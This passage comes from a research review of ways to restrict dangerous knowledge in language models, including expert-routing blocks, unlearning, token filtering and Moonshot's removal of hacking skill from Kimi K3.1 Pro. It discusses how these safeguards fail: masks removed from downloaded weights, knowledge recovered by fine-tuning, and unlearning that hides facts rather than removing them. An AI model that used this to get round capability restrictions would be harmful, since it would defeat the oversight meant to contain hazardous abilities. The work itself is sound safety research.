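The separation depended on how much of each layer the team copied. When they copied only the MLPs and had the experts share attention, as most mixtures of experts do, the experts took on their intended roles in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters but not in one with 3 billion. A model from a second family failed in a similar way at 1.7 billion. When the team copied attention too, the separation worked in all five models they tried, but the largest had only 3 billion parameters before copying.

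### Letting documents sort the experts

All three designs need someone to choose the domains or skills. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses document boundaries instead. During training, it averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document and keeps the experts with the highest averages as that document's pool. The router can then send the document's tokens only to experts in the pool. Since a document usually keeps to one subject, experts that often share a pool come to specialize in related subjects. The pool size varies randomly between documents, so the model learns to work with few or many experts.

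EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active per token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. When the team grouped tokens by their routing, they found groups for health, US politics, and film and music reviews. In a standard model, the same analysis produced groups for prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

The team then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on exam questions, compared with 10 for the standard model. With an eighth of them, it lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. One sample prompt containing a few worked questions was enough to select the experts for a subject.

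They also tried introducing the pools only in the last 50 billion tokens of a standard model's training. The table shows scores on MMLU, another set of exam questions.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Pools introduced late |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

A developer with a finished model could thus get part of the benefit without starting again.

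These experiments show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but a provider who wants to withhold biology needs to know whether the model loses biology if only those experts are removed. It might not, because other experts could hold some of the same knowledge, and the shared expert and attention learn from every document. Wang and colleagues suggest that providers could switch off biomedical experts for some users, but they don't test it. EMO would need evidence like DEMix's comparison with a retrained model.

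### Barring two groups from working together

If a model's experts each matched a domain, a developer could forbid its calendar experts and bookings experts from running together. Whether this would stop the model from combining knowledge from the two domains depends on what "together" means.

| The two groups may not both run | How their facts can still meet |
|---|---|
| In the same layer, for the same token | A later layer reads what an earlier layer added |
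| In any layer, for the same token | Attention collects both facts from earlier tokens |
| Anywhere in the same answer | The user asks two questions and combines the answers |

The first rule, which bars experts from the two groups from running in the same layer, is the easiest to add to a router, but it blocks almost nothing. For example, a calendar expert in layer 5 can add "Ana, Friday" to the residual stream, and a bookings expert in layer 6 can read the stream and add "table for twelve". An expert in layer 7 that belongs to neither group can then use both facts. Two-step questions need the experts to run in sequence anyway, so the rule doesn't stop the model from answering them.

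Earlier experts can even help to choose the later ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, used the fact that the residual stream is a sum to split each router score into parts. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the score of an expert in a given layer is

g · h₀ + g · (everything earlier attention layers added) + g · (everything earlier experts added)

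where h₀ stands for the input token. In four open models, the experts' part usually influenced the choice more than attention's did, except in the first few layers. So the calendar expert's output could be what leads the router to pick the bookings expert next.

The second rule restricts each token to one of the two groups of experts throughout the network. But if calendar experts process the word "Ana" and bookings experts process the word "restaurant", a later token can attend to both words and receive the information each group added. To prevent this, the developer would also have to limit which tokens can attend to each other, based on which experts processed them.

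This argument is based on the architecture. Li and colleagues traced influence without blocking anything, and none of the other studies prevented two groups of experts from running together and then asked questions that needed a fact from each. A model might be bad at passing facts between experts in this way, just as many small models are bad at combining facts they learned separately.

The model with four types of thinking comes closest to a test. Its router picks one expert for each token in each layer, so it obeys the first rule for every pair. Each token can still attend to all earlier tokens, whichever expert processed them. With 3 billion parameters before copying, the model solved 57.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 58.0% for an undivided model with similar training. These problems need both language and logic, so the rule evidently didn't stop the experts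 from contributing to the same solution. But the model wrote out its steps, and AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't check whether any of the knowledge was in only one expert.

Only the third rule prevents both groups from contributing to an answer, provided that attention and the shared experts haven't learned the same facts. A secure gate or a limited choice of GRAM profiles could provide the same crude block. The block works only while the provider runs the model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights controls the router and can remove the mask.

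## What restriction costs in general reasoning

A rule that keeps two groups of experts from contributing to the same answer also blocks legitimate work that needs both. Losing that work is one of three drawbacks a restriction can have, and studies often combine all three into a single score for how useful the model remains.

- The *general cost* is worse performance on things that have nothing to do with restaurants, such as drafting a letter.
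- The *neighbouring cost* is worse performance on similar subjects, such as hotel reservations.
- The *joint-task cost* is the loss of legitimate tasks that need bookings together with another domain, such as reserving a table on an evening when Ana is free.

Published studies usually measure how restriction affects general performance, and sometimes how it affects performance in neighbouring domains. The 6% compute penalty for selective gradient masking and GRAM's ratio of 0.96 on general text are both measures of the general effect. None of the experiments on a single network, including those below, measures the effect on tasks that combine domains.

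The DEMix result is the closest thing to a measurement of how restriction affects general reasoning. On new kinds of text, using only the best expert instead of a mixture raised perplexity by about 24%. But the mixture may have helped more with vocabulary and style than with combining facts, and banning one pair of domains would restrict a model far less than limiting it to one expert.

Evaluators could directly measure how much a restriction impairs joint tasks by asking a model harmless questions that need one fact from each domain, with the restriction on and off. For a crude block, a fall in accuracy would reflect both how well the block works and how much legitimate work it prevents. A block is worth having only if accuracy falls much further on the combinations it is meant to stop than on others, so the test would need both kinds of question.

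### Unlearning in models that write out their reasoning

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, tried to remove hazardous knowledge from two models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. They compared RMU, the method that scrambles a model's internal activity on text it should forget, with their own method, R²MU. They tested for the knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions. Another model, o3-mini, checked the written reasoning for clues, such as relevant facts, the elimination of a wrong option, or support for the right one. The figures below are percentages.

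| | 8B, before | 8B, RMU | 8B, R²MU | 14B, before | 14B, RMU | 14B, R²MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on WMDP | 62 | 31 | 31 | 76 | 31 | 31 |
| Reasoning that contains clues | 72 | 20 | 1 | 86 | 31 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 33 | 26 | 33 | 53 | 33 | 50 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 86 | 86 | 84 | 94 | 73 | 91 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 39 | 36 | 40 | 50 | 41 | 48 |
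| MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) | 53 | 46 | 46 | 73 | 68 | 68 |

RMU reduced the accuracy of the final answers to nearly the 25% expected from guessing, but a fifth of the smaller model's reasoning and almost a third of the larger model's still contained clues. A developer who checked only the answers would have thought the models had lost the knowledge.

The effect on mathematics varied widely. The larger model lost 21 percentage points on MATH-500, while the smaller one lost nothing there and about two problems out of 30 on AIME. NPO, the other standard method the team tried, reduced the larger model's scores to zero on all three reasoning tests.

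R²MU extends the scrambling to the reasoning that the model writes about the forget set. When the team did only this, the clues almost disappeared, but the models also lost much of their ability to reason about other subjects. The smaller model got nothing right on AIME, MATH-500 or GPQA. The team then added a loss term that keeps the model's internal activity on worked mathematics solutions close to that of the original model. With this term, the models kept nearly all their ability on the three tests.

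The collapse suggests that a model uses largely the same mechanisms to reason about a hazardous subject and about mathematics. The repair shows that a developer can still suppress reasoning on one subject while preserving it on another, at least when examples of the reasoning to protect are available. The protection extended somewhat beyond mathematics, since GPQA scores also held up, but MMLU scores stayed 5 to 7 points below the original model's. Some of that loss may reflect weaker knowledge of subjects close to the hazardous one, because MMLU includes questions on virology and medicine.

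### Damage near the target

Averages over many subjects can hide damage to a few. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how damage from unlearning spreads from the target to related topics. They started with 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and used Wikipedia to find up to 1,000 neighbours of each. An AI model then wrote 352,961 multiple-choice questions about these neighbours. The distance between two topics depends on how similar their Wikipedia articles are, according to a model that represents each article as a vector. The damage at distance x is

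average of (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after), over all topics at distance x

The team tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. Every method reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered on more distant topics. The recovery was smooth with ELM, while TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had found little loss of usefulness.

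Each method showed almost the same pattern on three other models, the largest with 34 billion parameters. Since the methods differed so much on the same model, at least part of the loss in neighbouring areas comes from the method and is therefore avoidable.

The methods also lowered accuracy much more on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the closest topics. They therefore damaged neighbouring knowledge while leaving much of the knowledge around the target in place, which is a poor combination. The distances between topics are imperfect, though. The closest topic to the herbicide Agent Orange was an album of the same name, and including such topics would make damage near the target look smaller than it is.

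Data filtering also reduces what a model learns about neighbouring subjects. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered more than they needed to, and the removed documents they sampled were often ordinary scientific papers, including one on liver disease caused by hepatitis B. Even a filter that removes only biology articles makes a model worse at medicine and chemistry, because biology helps it learn both. Shilov and colleagues expect this loss to grow as filters get better at finding biology.

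### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing smaller pieces of text can reduce the loss of neighbouring knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medicine out of a model while preserving biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. One sample document, an article about hydroponic farming, mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. A token filter can drop a few words from the article instead of keeping or discarding all of it, as a document filter must.

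A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not using the words on both sides, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford then treated the medical tokens in one of two ways. With *loss masking*, the model reads these tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. *Removal* also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model needed only 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the model trained with document filtering. By the measure Shilov and colleagues used, these are compute penalties of about 99.99% and 97%.

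The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medicine, token-filtered models were always better at biology than document-filtered models. The strictest filters made the models worse at everything.

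These are among the best results for removing one domain with little loss in others. But the boundary between medicine and biology is partly a matter of definition, and Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine. Someone who needed those subjects for biology would lose much more than the biology score reflects. Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier finds text about medicine, which isn't always the text that gives a model medical ability.

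### Do knowledge and reasoning use different parts of a network?

If knowledge and reasoning occupied different parameters, a developer could delete the knowledge and keep the reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for internal differences between the two. They recorded a model's internal state just before it answered a multiple-choice question, and trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from that state. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, by 69 and 22 percentage points on two sets of knowledge questions and by 18 and 11 points on two sets of reasoning questions. For the two other models, it barely beat that baseline on reasoning.

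The most likely explanation is that the model has a fact ready before it starts to write, but not an answer that takes several steps. This difference in timing doesn't show that facts and reasoning are located in different parts of the model. Wang and colleagues also found no significant difference between knowledge and reasoning tasks in how many values in the lower layers were close to zero. They didn't switch off any part of a model, and they make no claim about causes.

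In the same study, accuracy on science questions fell sharply in all the models tested when the team replaced the correct multiple-choice option with "none of the above". Models apparently choose some answers by recognizing the right option. A restriction could therefore damage a model's ability to work out an answer while leaving its multiple-choice score much the same.

Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the directions in which the weights can change by their average *curvature* over a large sample of text. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 documents, and another has a curvature of 100 for a single document and zero for the rest. The first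 direction's average is 1 and the second's is 0.1. A low average therefore suggests that few texts rely on a direction, though those few may rely on it heavily.

The team removed low-curvature directions from the MLPs in three of OLMo-2 7B's 32 layers and compared the edited model with the original.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
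| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3% to 16% |

The edit left logical reasoning almost unchanged but made the model worse at recalling facts, as one would expect if the two are partly separate. Its effect on arithmetic is harder to explain. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorized its sums or whether the edit broke a precise mechanism that few texts use. Perplexity on ordinary text also rose from 19.0 to 22.8, a general decline in performance that the reasoning scores don't capture.

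The edit also affects rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. This limits the edit's use for containment, because the basic facts of a dual-use science appear in thousands of documents, so the edit would probably have little effect on them.

Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, make the most optimistic case for separation. If a developer changes the weights by one small step along the gradient for a fact, then

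size of the change in reasoning loss ≈ step size × |fact gradient| × |reasoning gradient| × |cosine of the angle between them|

Removing a fact barely affects reasoning when the two gradients are at right angles, meaning their cosine is zero. Peng and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.11 between the gradients for recalling facts and for answering from supplied text, so a training step that removes a fact has about a ninth of the side effect it would have if the gradients pointed the same way. They then trained a model to forget which countries certain cities are in. Its recall fell from 100% to zero, but it still answered every question correctly when the prompt supplied the fact.

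The experiment covered only 15 facts, in a model with half a billion parameters. The formula applies to one small step, but unlearning takes many, and their side effects can add up. Peng and colleagues didn't measure the angle between facts and mathematics, and they call their evidence on mathematical reasoning suggestive.

### Skills built from other skills

Facts may be easier to separate from reasoning than skills are from one another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studied the separation of skills using tiny networks and artificial tasks. Each of four basic tasks is to determine whether a particular group of four digits, each 0 or 1, contains an odd number of ones. The combined task is to determine the same for all sixteen digits. A network that can do the basic tasks can easily work out the combined answer. For example, if three of the four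 groups have an odd number of ones, so does the whole set.

Of 40 networks trained on the combined task and its four parts, 27 learned the combined task. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it, even after two billion examples.

This dependence is encouraging for data filtering, but a basic skill may support many combined skills, and leaving it out could make all of them harder to learn, including the useful ones. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and don't know how often real subjects depend on one another so strongly.

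They also tried to cut a skill out of a trained network. They trained networks on two combined tasks, each built from its own basic tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least for one task. The other task was often still partly recoverable after a little retraining, although this varied between networks. Further training with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero separated the two tasks much better.

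Researchers tried to prune Llama-3.2-1B down to only what it needed to predict Python code. After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, so the method found no distinct set of Python neurons. The researchers didn't test how much the pruned models still knew about other subjects, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such pruning would remove that knowledge.

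### How local are facts, and how general is joining?

Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a model's abilities come from many separate circuits, each learned for a particular task, or from something closer to a single algorithm. People who think dangerous knowledge can be removed with little loss of general reasoning need the first picture to be roughly right for facts, while those who doubt that combination can be blocked with so little loss need the second to be roughly right for combining them. Both groups could be correct, since a model might store facts in one way and combine them in another.

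There is good evidence that a model can lose rare facts, or never learn a subject its developer leaves out before training, without much harm to its general reasoning. Token filtering removed most of a model's medical knowledge with little damage to the rest of its science, and Merullo and colleagues weakened recall without harming logic. The evidence is weaker for removing knowledge from finished models, where all eight methods in *RippleBench* damaged neighbouring topics, and for removing common knowledge or skills such as arithmetic.

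The argument against restriction assumes that a model uses the same ability to combine facts on any subject, whether viruses or trains. If so, damaging that ability would harm reasoning on every subject. To spare general reasoning, a developer would need to block only certain combinations, which requires a way to identify what each combination is about.

Two results fit this argument. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, an attempt to suppress reasoning about one subject destroyed mathematical reasoning. When Merullo and colleagues removed the directions that few texts use, logical reasoning survived, presumably because it relies on mechanisms that many texts use.

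Experiments with small models, however, suggest that joining facts is not a single general ability. In the study by Karmim and colleagues, practice at joining facts about one group of people didn't help with another group. But the largest recent models can join real facts that few documents connect. Joining may become more general as models improve, which would make a narrow block harder to build.

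All this evidence about combining knowledge is indirect, because none of these researchers tried to block a combination while keeping both of its parts. Their results on removal can't replace such a test, since showing that a model can forget virology without getting worse at mathematics doesn't show what it would lose if it kept virology and chemistry but couldn't use them together. The edited OLMo model is, if anything, a discouraging example, since it could still answer questions about facts in its prompt after losing some of the same kind of knowledge from memory.

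The need to recognize content is a practical difficulty as well as a theoretical one. Suppose 1,000 requests to the office assistant need both calendars and bookings, and one of them would reveal Ana's party. Blocking all requests that combine the two would stop 999 legitimate requests along with that one. To block fewer legitimate requests, the system has to distinguish a request about the party from a request for a table before it reveals the party.

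Rathi and Radford's results suggest that this may be hard. After token filtering, a simple classifier could still use the models' internal states to tell medical text from other text almost as well as with an unfiltered model. It had much more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the broad distinction is easy because the model wasn't trained on medical text, so medical words are unfamiliar. Under a composition block, the model knows both domains well, so neither would be unfamiliar. The system would have to recognize a forbidden combination from its meaning, which may require much of the knowledge that the block is supposed to keep apart.

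## What released models show after a domain is left out of training

No developer is known to have released a model that is blocked from combining knowledge across domains, but some have released models after leaving a dangerous domain out of some or all of their training. These models still learned neighbouring subjects. If such a model can do what the missing material would have taught it, it may have rebuilt the ability from what it did learn, as Barez and colleagues expect models to do after unlearning.

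### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in November it published the model's weights. Anyone can now download the model, run it privately and train it further. Moonshot can't recall it, so the company tried to make it worse at hacking before publishing the weights. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

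Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3, which came out in July, with much more training. As that training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

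Moonshot then compared two versions of the model that followed the same recipe apart from the removal, according to Antipov (2026) in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*. In each task of the company's own test, the model receives a program with a real flaw, along with the source code and a short hint. It has three attempts to take control of the program in an isolated environment. The scores below come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

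| Model | Solved within three attempts | Estimated success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% | 54% |
| K3.1 Pro, security material removed (released) | 81.0% | 43% |

The estimates in the last column assume that all tasks are equally hard and that attempts are independent. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, then

score = 1 − (1 − p)³

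The estimates are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty, but they show that allowing three attempts hides part of the effect. The removal also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the released model kept 83% of the improvement over K3, or about 72% on single attempts.

The test may also be too small to show that the removal did anything. The three scores match 7, 19 and 17 tasks solved out of 21, and the 85.7% that Constantin reports for a rival model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, matches 18. The test could instead have some multiple of 21 tasks. But if it has only 21, the model solved only two fewer tasks with the domain left out, which could easily be luck. Antipov attributes the gap to deliberate intervention and may well be right, but so small a difference wouldn't establish that.

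### Why most of the skill survived

The released model may have built its hacking skill from general programming skill. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do with unusual input and carry out a long series of steps already has much of what an attacker needs. Antipov reports that Moonshot thinks progress in these general skills improves a model's hacking even when nobody trains it to hack. Similarly, an office assistant that had never read about surprise parties could still discover Ana's if it became good enough at comparing calendars with bookings. If this is what happened, removing more security text would achieve little, and a composition block would be worth having if anyone could build one.

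Much of the security material may also have remained in the training data. Programmers discuss security in bug reports, manuals and update notes, and a filter strict enough to catch all of it would also remove a lot of ordinary programming text. The removal also seems to have come late. Maier places it in reinforcement learning and in mid-training, a stage that follows the main pre-training, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. K3.1 Pro presumably kept what K3 had learned about hacking. If so, the comparison shows how far an existing skill grew without special material, not whether a missing skill re-formed. The remedy would then be to use a better filter from the start of training.

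Practice could also explain the result. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing tasks, and many programming tasks involve finding a fault and working out what triggers it. A model that does this thousands of times learns a skill by using it, which is different from combining two pieces of knowledge when a question requires both. A composition block would not affect such a skill once the model had learned it. To keep the model from learning it, Moonshot would have had to drop debugging exercises, which would have made the model less useful to the programmers it was meant for.

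The test's design also makes missing knowledge matter less. The model receives the source code and a hint, so it doesn't have to remember the flaw from training or find it unaided.

All these explanations predict a score between 33.3% and 90.5%, so the published scores can't distinguish between them. Moonshot would have to train a model from scratch without security text, and check samples of what the filter let through, to find out how much of the skill comes from leftover material. It would have to vary the amount of debugging in reinforcement learning, while holding the data fixed, to find out how much comes from practice. If the skill still appeared in a model trained without leftover material or debugging practice, recombination would be the most likely explanation. Few organizations could afford such runs at this scale, since the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but smaller models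 could give a first indication.

Moonshot says the released model kept its ability in ordinary programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores make a large loss unlikely, but detecting a small one would require testing the unfiltered version on the same benchmark.

### Tests by government institutes

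The figures from Moonshot's own test are hard to interpret without an outside reference. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public test with 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). This score isn't comparable to K3's 33.3% on Moonshot's test, which counts only complete takeovers. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and K3 never achieved a complete takeover there, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Moonshot's tasks were therefore probably easier for K3, or came with more help, so the newer model's 81% on them doesn't mean that it can break into four out of five programs.

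AISI tested the released K3.1 Pro in December. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) uses three simulated company networks to compare the model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Faisal (2026) gives the detailed results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
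| Small company with basic protection, starting inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Harder version, starting outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured, with no planted weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The institute tested Kimi as released and Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off, yet Kimi refused none of the tasks. With so few attempts, the institute could have missed a modest difference between the models. The networks also had no active defenders.

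In July, the institute had estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in offensive hacking. Kimi came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, near the short end of that range, so removing the security material didn't leave it noticeably further behind than open models usually are. The unfiltered version might have been even closer, but the institute didn't test it. The institute also didn't test how well Kimi writes attacks against individual programs, the skill that Moonshot had measured before and after the removal. The December results therefore show how capable the released model is but provide almost no evidence of the removal's effect.

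### Language models that never learned dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues provide a much cleaner comparison. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the full dataset, and released them all. They filtered the text from the start of pre-training, so the filtered models had no earlier version from which to inherit knowledge of dual-use biology, whereas K3.1 Pro could have inherited hacking skill from K3.

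The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology, and the team observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The questions, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, tested whether a model knew certain facts rather than whether it could carry out a project.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, in 10,000 steps. That is about 600 times as much text as Roland and colleagues used to attack each domain in GRAM. The filtered models held up well, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. This is some evidence against recombination, because if the models could have assembled the missing knowledge from the rest of their biology, a little further training should have brought it out.

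But the filter caught ordinary scientific papers too, so it removed many of the facts a model could have combined to infer what was left out. Models of this size are also poor at joining facts they learned separately, as the experiments with invented people showed. A model hundreds of times larger might infer more from the same text.

The filtered models could still use dual-use biology supplied in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with *circuit breaking*, further training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes a chosen subject. This gave some protection against information in the prompt, but none of the combinations they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

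O'Brien and colleagues' results support leaving a domain out of training when its facts are hard to find elsewhere, but much less so when the model has a search tool that would return them.

### Releases without an unfiltered twin

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. The training data excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, such as animals and plants, but included the genomes of a vast range of living things and of viruses that infect bacteria. The model was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses, so the related sequences in its training data had evidently not made up for the missing ones.

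The exclusion was easier to weaken with further training than to get around by inference. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained the published model further on viruses of the excluded kind, and it regained part of the missing ability. The recovery was limited, and predicting a sequence falls far short of designing anything that works.

There is no otherwise identical version of Evo 2 trained on all the genomes to compare it with. Viruses vary a great deal and may be hard to predict, so the model might have performed somewhat poorly on them even if its developers had left nothing out. The further training shows that missing data caused at least part of the poor performance.

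OpenAI also filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards out of the pre-training data for its 2025 open models, gpt-oss, according to the model card. If the models do poorly in one of these subjects, the filter could be the reason, but so could their size, the rest of their training data, or a tendency to refuse. If they do well, the filter may have missed documents, or the models may have worked out what was missing. Separating these causes would require an otherwise identical model trained without the filter.

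The absence of known misuse wouldn't show that the filter worked either. People who wanted to misuse such a model might have chosen a stronger one, failed for reasons unrelated to the filter, or succeeded without anyone noticing. Companies also choose what to publish, and a company whose filter achieved nothing has little reason to announce it. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing a comparison in which its own precaution appears to have had only a modest effect.

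### Biology and hacking compared

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | O'Brien and colleagues' models | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material left out | Security text and exercises | Documents on dual-use biology | Viruses of complex organisms |
| Stages affected | Apparently only later training | All of pre-training | All of training |
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 6.9 billion | Up to 40 billion |
| Unfiltered twin | Yes, not released | Yes, released | No |
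| Ability afterwards | Mostly kept | Much reduced | Poor |
| Effect of further training on the domain | Not known | Slow recovery | Partial recovery |

Taken at face value, these cases suggest that factual biology is easier to leave out than hacking skill. This is plausibly because a model can't deduce an arbitrary fact about an organism unless it has been given the fact or something that implies it. But a program's behaviour follows from its code, which an attacker often has. A model that understands code well can find a flaw by reasoning and run the program to check.

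The comparison is badly confounded, though. Moonshot's hacking model is about 400 times larger than the filtered biology models. Moonshot removed material late, from a model that could already hack, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start and removed more than they had to. In testing, the hacking model received the code and a hint, while the biology models had to answer most questions from memory. Any one of these differences could produce the pattern in the table, even if the two domains were equally easy to remove.

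The module experiments offer a fairer comparison because they treat several domains the same way within one model. In both GRAM and the models with adapters, cybersecurity was harder to remove than nuclear physics or Lisp, as expected if cybersecurity draws heavily on ordinary computing. But the gap between cybersecurity and nuclear physics was small, and the experiments measured how well the models predicted cybersecurity papers, not how well they could hack.

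The difference between facts and skills may also matter more than the difference between biology and computing. Some work in biology depends on planning experiments and interpreting results, which a model could learn from other sciences, and some attacks on software depend on an obscure fact about one product. O'Brien and colleagues tested mainly the factual part of biology, and Moonshot mainly the practical part of hacking. A fair test would cover facts and skills in both domains, with the same model and equally thorough filters. Until someone runs it, the evidence reasonably supports the claim that leaving documents out can keep specialist facts from a small model, but only suggests that models relearn hacking skills from ordinary programming.

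## How a restriction on combination could be verified

To test a filtered model, evaluators only have to find out whether it lacks an ability. A developer who claims to have built a composition block has more to show: that the model knows both domains, can still join other things, and fails only when it has to join those two. Barez and colleagues list three things that evaluators should examine after unlearning, and all three apply to a block:

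- whether the model can rebuild the ability indirectly, for example by assembling a security exploit from basic programming concepts
- whether the knowledge that remains can combine to recreate it
- whether the restriction withstands deliberate attempts to undo it

They also want evaluators to check whether the ability returns over long interactions, since most tests happen soon after unlearning. The second item matters most for a composition block, because both pieces of knowledge stay in the model by design.

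### What a low score leaves open

A model that fails a set of questions may lack the knowledge, or may have it and not express it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, points out that many removal methods are evaluated as if a model's answers to a question set were enough to show what it still knows. Methods that act only while the model is running can suppress the answers but leave the internal representation of the knowledge intact. Multi-step questions can reveal some knowledge that direct questions miss, but they also test only the model's answers.

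Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Their example is the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. Suppose it had been 1949. If unlearning really removes the year, the weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. Writing Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning process, they require

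I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This resembles non-interference, applied to the weights instead of the model's answers.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model. Deeb and Roger estimate it through *elicitation*, an attempt to bring out an ability that seems absent.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

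They divide the forgotten facts into five groups of 157, retrain the model on four of the groups, and test it on the fifth. They choose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, so learning when one event happened doesn't teach the model when another did. If the model improves on the fifth group, it must still have had those facts. The score is

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

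Deeb and Roger retrained models after applying three unlearning methods, including RMU, and the recovery rate for facts from pre-training was at least 88%. The methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. As a check, Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen their invented birthdays, and it scored only 31% on multiple-choice questions about the birthdays left out of the retraining.

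When the model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, the recovery rate under two of the methods was below 35%. Deeb and Roger conclude that tests with fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. This complicates testing a composition block, because invented facts are the easiest to control.

Failure to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone, either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining the model on some facts would not recover the others. This test also doesn't work for skills such as coding, which evaluators can't easily divide into independent pieces.

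Combining two domains is partly a skill. Suppose we retrain the office assistant on questions that combine calendars with restaurant bookings, and it then answers new questions of that kind. It may already have had the ability, or the retraining may have taught it. To tell which, we need to know how much the model had to learn during retraining.

### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of this. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct answer in bits. After n examples, they calculate

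excess description length = (sum of those losses) − n × (final model's average loss on new examples)

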